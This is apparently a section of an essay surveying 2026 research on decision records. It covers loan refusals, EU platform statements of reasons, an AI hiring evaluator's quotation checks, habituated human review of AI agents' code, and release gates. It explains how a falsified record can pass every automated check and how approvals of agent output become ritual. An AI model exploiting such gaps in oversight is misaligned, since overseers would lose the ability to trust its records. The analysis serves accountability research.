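Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, gives the most careful account of what a record of a single decision should contain. It concerns decisions that neither a look at the facts nor a mechanical rule can settle. Such a record is sufficient if what it states about the decision is true and if a reader who has only the record, and the items it cites, can do four things:

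- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- bound it, meaning work out what people may and may not rely on it for;
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible;
- challenge it.

Brandes also separates four properties that people tend to run together. The last column applies them to Ms A.

| Property | What it means | Who or what can establish it | How the lender's record could fail |
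|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the right fields, filled in and consistent with each other | Software | The field for appeals is blank |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | A reader | The field says "contact the responsible department" |
| Fidelity | The record is true | Evidence from outside the record | It says the officer compared the dates of birth, but the officer didn't |
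| Merits | The decision was right | Someone who judges the rule, the evidence and how the decider applied them | Ms A qualified for the loan |

A sufficient record is adequate and faithful, but the decision in it may be wrong. To show that a record can have some of these properties without the others, Brandes wrote sample records and four sets of automatic checks. One record concerned a disputed label for an item in a dataset. Two annotators had voted for the label and one against, and a model had sided with the minority. Brandes then falsified the record by changing the dissent to agreement and calling the result unanimous. The false version read well and passed every check. Only a comparison with a log that the decider had not written could expose it. Zhao proved the same limit for claims about agents.

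Another record accurately described a bad decision. The rule was to flag a change to a clinical trial's main outcome if researchers made it after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before then. The record included both dates and showed that the system had never compared them. It passed the checks too, but any reader who applied the rule to the dates would find the mistake and could see from the record where to object. Exposing errors is a real benefit of good records, so it would be perverse to count a record as defective for doing so.

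Passing the most basic check means very little, because the record format that Brandes used accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer a reader's questions were empty. The format's own sample records passed all four sets of checks even though they were boilerplate, listing the same appeal route for a disputed label and for the admission of a piece of software.

Sufficiency is also a different standard from appropriate reliance. A faithful record lists the evidence the decider considered. If the officer never noticed the date of birth, a faithful record would leave it out, so a sufficient record of Ms A's refusal could omit the one fact that made it wrong to rely on the score. To judge reliance, people also need to know what the officer could have seen.

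The requirement to bound a decision would have helped earlier in the chain. If the credit agency's file had included the note "matched by name only; does not establish identity", the officer would have had a reason to check before refusing anyone.

### What 25 platforms wrote

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms and checked them against ten questions that a sufficient record should answer.

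| Question | Does the database format provide for an answer? | Statements that answered in full, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | In part | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decider use? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, where does it apply and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
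| What does the result not establish? | In part | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can anyone re-derive the decision? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 statements gave no reason in any free text. Most of these only repeated the rule or the category, or described the process. In one of the better statements, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension because the extension requested two named permissions that it didn't use. At the other extreme, a platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

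The missing appeal routes are a less serious problem than they seem, because the public database has no field for them. The Act requires platforms to tell affected users how to seek redress, but Brandes did not see the statements those users received.

The sample is also small, and 23 of the 25 statements came from one day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Partway through, Brandes adopted a stricter reading of the grading rule and reports the results under both readings. Each 7 in the table drops to 1 under the stricter one. One author wrote the sample records, the automatic checks and most of the defects used to test them, and no outside readers tried to use the records. The counts are only a rough indication of what platforms write. The false record that passes every check is stronger evidence, because one example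 proves that this can happen.

### A genuine quotation and a doubtful rating

A record can also include the evidence for a rating, such as a quotation from a job interview. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested whether checking such quotations improves an AI's recommendations. A language model wrote answers for fictional applicants in software engineering, customer support and operations. An AI evaluator judged each answer on three criteria and quoted the words that supported each judgement. Software then searched the answer for each quotation. The system recommended advancing an applicant only if it had verified favourable evidence on all three criteria.

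In the final test, the software verified quotations for 608 of 648 judgements, but this check hardly changed how often the system's recommendations disagreed with the reference judgements. It reduced the definite recommendations from 200 to 195, and the number of those that disagreed from 9 to 8. In an earlier round, it reduced definite recommendations from 198 to 192 and left the disagreements at 26.

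Alsayed explains that a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, ambiguous or too weak to support the judgement. For example, an applicant may have said "I told the customer I would look into it" without showing that they can solve a customer's problem. Searching for the quotation can't reveal this because it doesn't test what the words mean.

A second safeguard withheld a recommendation unless differently worded versions of the same answer all got the same definite result. In the earlier round it withheld 26 recommendations, of which 11 had disagreed with the references. In the final test it withheld 11, of which only one had disagreed. The log entry "consistency check passed" would be accurate in either round, but its value as evidence depends on how well the check works, which nobody can learn from the entry.

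The disagreements aren't confirmed errors, because the reference judgements came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers, and no expert in these occupations checked them. The experiment therefore can't establish how often a hiring system would be wrong about real people.

### What an approval proves

The lender could also have a second officer approve each refusal. An approval in the log would prove that someone using that officer's account clicked a button, but not that they had read the file.

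Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, call it ritual review when people keep signing off on things they no longer understand. Their example is a programmer who approves code because the automatic tests have passed. The log entry is the same as if the programmer had read every line. They expect ritual review whenever decisions arrive faster than people can examine them. An officer who reviews 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but if an AI agent produces 400, the officer has 72 seconds. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how reviewers behave under this pressure.

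Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects over the same period.

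Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call habituation, partly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. This is weak evidence, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. They also found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the calendar date, which is better evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. But they had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that improvement.

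A longer gap between the timestamps in these records doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review. The median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues think the code spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

A better test is to plant errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. Suppose the lender puts 50 test files with mismatched dates of birth into the officers' queue, and the officers stop 10 of them. An approval is then weak evidence that the dates of birth match, because officers miss four mismatches in five. If they had stopped 48, the same approval would be much better evidence. Even then, the test would measure how well officers review files in general, and it could not show what one officer was thinking about Ms A.

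An approval can also come too late. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that a checkpoint after a payment has gone out only records consent when it no longer matters. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 4 independent checking and 1 a way for people to contest an action. These figures cover only what is publicly described, and developers may have other controls.

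### Records that can stop a release

All these records describe a procedure after the fact. Azarang proposes using records earlier, to block an AI system's release if the records don't support releasing it. In the case behind this proposal, an organisation's automatic gate was supposed to prevent untested releases. The gate let a release through based on 14 evidence records, although the field for identifying the tested system was empty in every one.

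Under Azarang's proposal, a release is justifiable only if four conditions hold. Each compares two things that ought to match.

| Condition | What must match | A reason to block the lender's release |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The software package tested and the package released | Someone rebuilt the package after the tests, and its digest changed |
| Behavioural continuity | Everything that affects the system's behaviour, such as the model, instructions, tools and settings | The package is the same, but the provider has updated the model |
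| Evidence continuity | The test results and the configuration they describe | The results come from last month's configuration |
| Authority continuity | The approval and what the lender releases | The manager approved another version, had no right to approve this one, or approved it before the results existed |

Azarang also grades how strictly an organisation controls its releases:

| Level | What a release requires |
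|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Approval by an entitled person, with no evidence required |
| 2 | A passed automatic test, with nothing to tie the result to a particular version |
| 3 | A passed test whose result is tied to the digest of the version tested |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, and an approval that refers to the same digest |

The level numbers do not measure safety. Level 2 is not necessarily better than level 1, for example, because a test and an approval protect against different mistakes. The important step is to level 3, the first level at which the evidence identifies what it is about.

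The scale can be used to compare what an organisation says it does with what its records confirm. Azarang applied it to 30 public software projects, including 15 chosen because they used tools for signed evidence about their software. All 15 declared level 3. Their published records confirmed that level for five projects and fell short of it for two. The other eight could not be graded, seven of them because they had published only source code on the site examined, with no finished package to check.

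This test measured only the artifact continuity part of the proposal and some of authority continuity. It did not measure whether test results were current or whether the full configuration matched. No platform in Azarang's survey records a digest of the full configuration by default.

The proposal is still a good answer to the complaint that records only describe. If the lender tested version 12 and released version 13, the results for version 12 do not by themselves support the release, even if a senior manager approved it. Software can detect the mismatch and block the release without judging anyone's reasoning. If everything matches, the lender knows that its accuracy figures describe the system that scored Ms A, which must be true for an officer to rely on the system's track record.

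People still have to decide what counts as a match between the test environment and the live one. The two always differ somewhat, so Azarang requires an advance list of which differences should block a release and which shouldn't. If the lender listed differences in its credit-file search as harmless, it could switch to matching by name alone without triggering a refusal.

The lender also has to choose the tests and the pass mark, so a system could meet all four conditions after a test on 20 applicants, none of them recent arrivals. Azarang says that the authority condition does not measure whether the person giving approval thought about it. The conditions apply to a system's release, so even if the lender reached level 4, an officer could still refuse Ms A despite the wrong date of birth.

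### What to keep for a later judge

The threshold rule indicates what else a later judge would need.

| What the record should hold | In Ms A's case | What the judge can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Information available at the time | Everything on the screen, including details the officer did not use | Whether there was a reason to doubt the score |
| Known limits of the tool | The error rates the lender had that day, for the model and for file matching, by type of case | How likely the score and the file were to be right |
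| Alternatives | Whether the officer could phone Ms A or pass the file to a colleague, and how long that would take | What the officer gave up by relying on the score |
| Checks made | Which details the officer compared, and the results | Whether another check was worth the effort |

A judge could use this record to repeat the reasoning about the mismatched date and conclude that the officer should have phoned Ms A. That conclusion depends both on the facts in the record and on valuing the harm of a wrongful refusal at 2,000 euros. The lender could prove what standard it had adopted by writing that figure down in advance, but this would not show whether the standard was fair.

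The lender should save these things when the officer makes the decision. Brandes includes a check that flags any record created more than 24 hours afterwards, since readers can't tell a late but honest account from reasons invented later. However, the check relies on the record's own timestamp, which can be false.

Such a record may take some work to assemble. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) argues that no single log format captures how an automated decision came about, because models, business rules and the software that enforces policy each produce their own data. It proposes a format with lighter and fuller versions, so that an organisation can keep less about routine decisions. This saves effort, but Ms A's refusal would have looked routine until she complained, so it might have had only a lighter record.

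### Privacy and records written for show

A full record of what the officer saw would contain another person's debts, stored under Ms A's name. Under the GDPR, keeping a log is itself a use of personal data. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much information about people's requests to have their data erased. The paper advises organisations to log only what is essential and set a date for deleting it. Ms A's lender could store "date of birth: no match" instead of the stranger's whole credit file. That would preserve the reason for doubt, though an investigator would have to get the file from the agency.

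Detailed records also expose staff to monitoring. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling".

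People who expect to be judged by a record have a reason to write it in a way that makes them look good. In the same survey, 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. One reported that colleagues had changed information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. These are self-reports from people recruited online, so they can't establish how common such conduct is. If officers had to record every check, some would probably tick "date of birth compared" without looking. An automatic log of which parts of the file they opened would be harder to fake, but it would also mean watching them more closely.
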